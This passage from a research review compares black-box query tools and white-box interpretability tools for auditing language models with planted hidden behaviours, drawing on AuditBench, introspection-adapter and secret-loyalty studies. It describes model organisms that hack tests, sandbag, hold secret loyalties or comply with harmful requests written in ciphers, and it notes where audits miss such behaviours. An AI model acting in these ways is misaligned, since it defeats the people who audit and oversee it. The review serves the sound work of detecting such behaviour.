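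The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most runs it also had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the average success rates:

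| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses model internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text that isn't formatted as a conversation. In a "scaffolded" tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. Here, the direction was the difference between the model's activations for honest and dishonest answers.

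Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. On models trained with documents and SFT, the average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% across the five white-box tools. On models trained with conversations and SFT, it was about 34% with or without these tools. On the KTO models, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained with documents and 3.8 for those trained with conversations.

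Each of these groups contains only 14 models, so one behaviour can change the average a lot. One model in the first group argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. That difference added 5.8 points to the oracles' average for the group. Two of the scaffolded query tools identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

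The best query tools also helped more on some models than on others. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained with documents and SFT, and 82.6% on those trained with documents and KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained with conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write similar documents when it continues raw text, much as backdoored models output their poisoned examples when tested with the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. On the hardest group, trained with conversations and KTO, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

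### Why useful tools can fail to help an agent

Before running the full agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools separately on a simpler task. They gave a tool's output to a language model, which either guessed the behaviour from it or, knowing the behaviour, judged whether the output was good evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, a result they call the tool-to-agent gap.

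This is partly because the agent often didn't use its tools, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the plain version of text completion, it never called that tool. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding avoids both problems by generating many varied inputs for the agent.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were irrelevant to the planted behaviour.

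The agent didn't always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with evidence from queries. Petri's reports described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

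### What a lower score measures

Anyone with the weights can also use every query method, so an ideal agent could ignore an unhelpful white-box tool and do just as well as with chat alone. If an agent's success rate falls from 35.5% to 22.3% when it gets honesty steering, the drop shows that the tool misled the agent, not that the weights contain less information than the outputs.

Scaffolding provides the clearest evidence that these scores mostly reflect the tools. Text completion succeeded about 35% of the time without scaffolding and 58.0% with it, although both versions use the same access to the model. That difference is larger than the average benefit of white-box tools on any group of models.

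Better design can improve white-box tools just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new honesty-steering tool on the two groups of AuditBench models trained with documents. The agent succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time with the new tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The new tool did about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same groups. This comparison is rough because results in other papers may be for older versions of the KTO models, which Sheshadri and colleagues retrained after finding faulty examples in the training data. They then repeated their experiments on the retrained models.

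AuditBench also gave the query tools some practical advantages. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens returned results only from 50 general prompts, which the agent could not change. If those prompts didn't trigger the model's hidden behaviour, the activations might contain little trace of it. With a scaffolded tool, the agent could give a hint and get answers to up to 100 new prompts. The 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, so the comparison did not hold computation constant either.

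The agent never had a white-box tool and a scaffolded query tool in the same run. The experiment therefore measures what each tool adds to chat, but not what internal access adds to the best query methods, which is what an auditor with good query tools needs to know.

White-box tools may have looked better on these models than they would in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its activations. A behaviour that arose more gradually during ordinary training might be harder to detect.

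### Queries beyond ordinary chat

The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they use only text inputs and outputs. But a user of a chat service can't normally submit raw text without the conversation format or have the model write the user's next message. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of black-box access includes such non-standard options. A company could offer them to auditors without revealing any activations.

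For an outside auditor with only a chat interface, the relevant success rate is therefore 35.5%. An auditor with the weights could run the model and use scaffolded text completion, which had a success rate of 58.0%. AuditBench thus supports giving auditors more than chat access, although the improvement comes from controlling the model's input and not from examining its internals.

### Common behaviours and rare ones

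All 14 behaviours in AuditBench are semantic, so enough queries would reveal them. Many, such as flattery and self-promotion, also often appear in ordinary conversations. The agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. An auditor can find such behaviours by talking to the model about a range of subjects, which is far easier than guessing a phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

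Queries do much worse on narrower behaviours. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five query methods never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served. Access to the weights could help more in such cases, though the failure of queries doesn't prove that it would.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that access to the weights can help auditors. They trained known behaviours into hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a single adapter that makes these versions describe their own behaviour when asked. An auditor who has the weights of a suspect model built on the same base can attach the adapter and ask the model about its behaviour.

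One test used nine models that behave normally in plain text but comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. An auditor with only queries would have to write requests in the right cipher to see this. With the adapter, another language model summarised each model's answers into five guesses, and one of them was right 57.8% of the time on average. The method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The descriptions mentioned compliance with harmful requests but not the cipher, so an auditor would learn of the problem but not what triggers it.

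The adapter was less decisive on models from the earlier games. On the two sandbaggers from the game by Taylor and colleagues, 33.0% of its answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar models that don't sandbag. On a replica of the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits, while the model without the adapter revealed 2. But it never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

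On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next best tool, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' corrected results, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, which is not clearly different from the adapter's rate. The adapter depends on a large collection of labelled models as well as the suspect model's weights. As with Khilar's reference models, some of its success comes from information about other fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

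### Activations and better readers

White-box tools can also appear useful because the auditor is weak. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, and the native language of an essay's author. They gave the model either the text or written descriptions of its own activations at four to eight places in the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question.

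This suggests that Qwen3-8B represents facts about a text that it can't report reliably when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The stronger model didn't need the activations, which had only made information already in the text easier for a weaker model to use.

Activations have been less useful for predicting what a model would do in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested whether auditors could predict if editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. An auditor who can query the model can make the edit and compare the answers instead of predicting the effect.
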